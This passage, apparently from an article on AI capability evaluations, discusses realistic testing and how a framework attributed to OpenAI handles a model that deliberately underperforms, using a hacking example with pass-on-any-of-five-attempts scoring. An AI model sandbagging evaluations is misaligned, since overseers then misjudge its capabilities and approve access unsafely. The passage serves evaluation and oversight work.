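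More realistic tests help, and so does replaying real tasks with the private details removed. For a model that deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to bring out its full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit. In the hacking example, the company might count a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of its five attempts. If that raised the success rate at 10 million tokens from 17 to 35 percent, the company could no longer approve internet access even with 2.5 million tokens.
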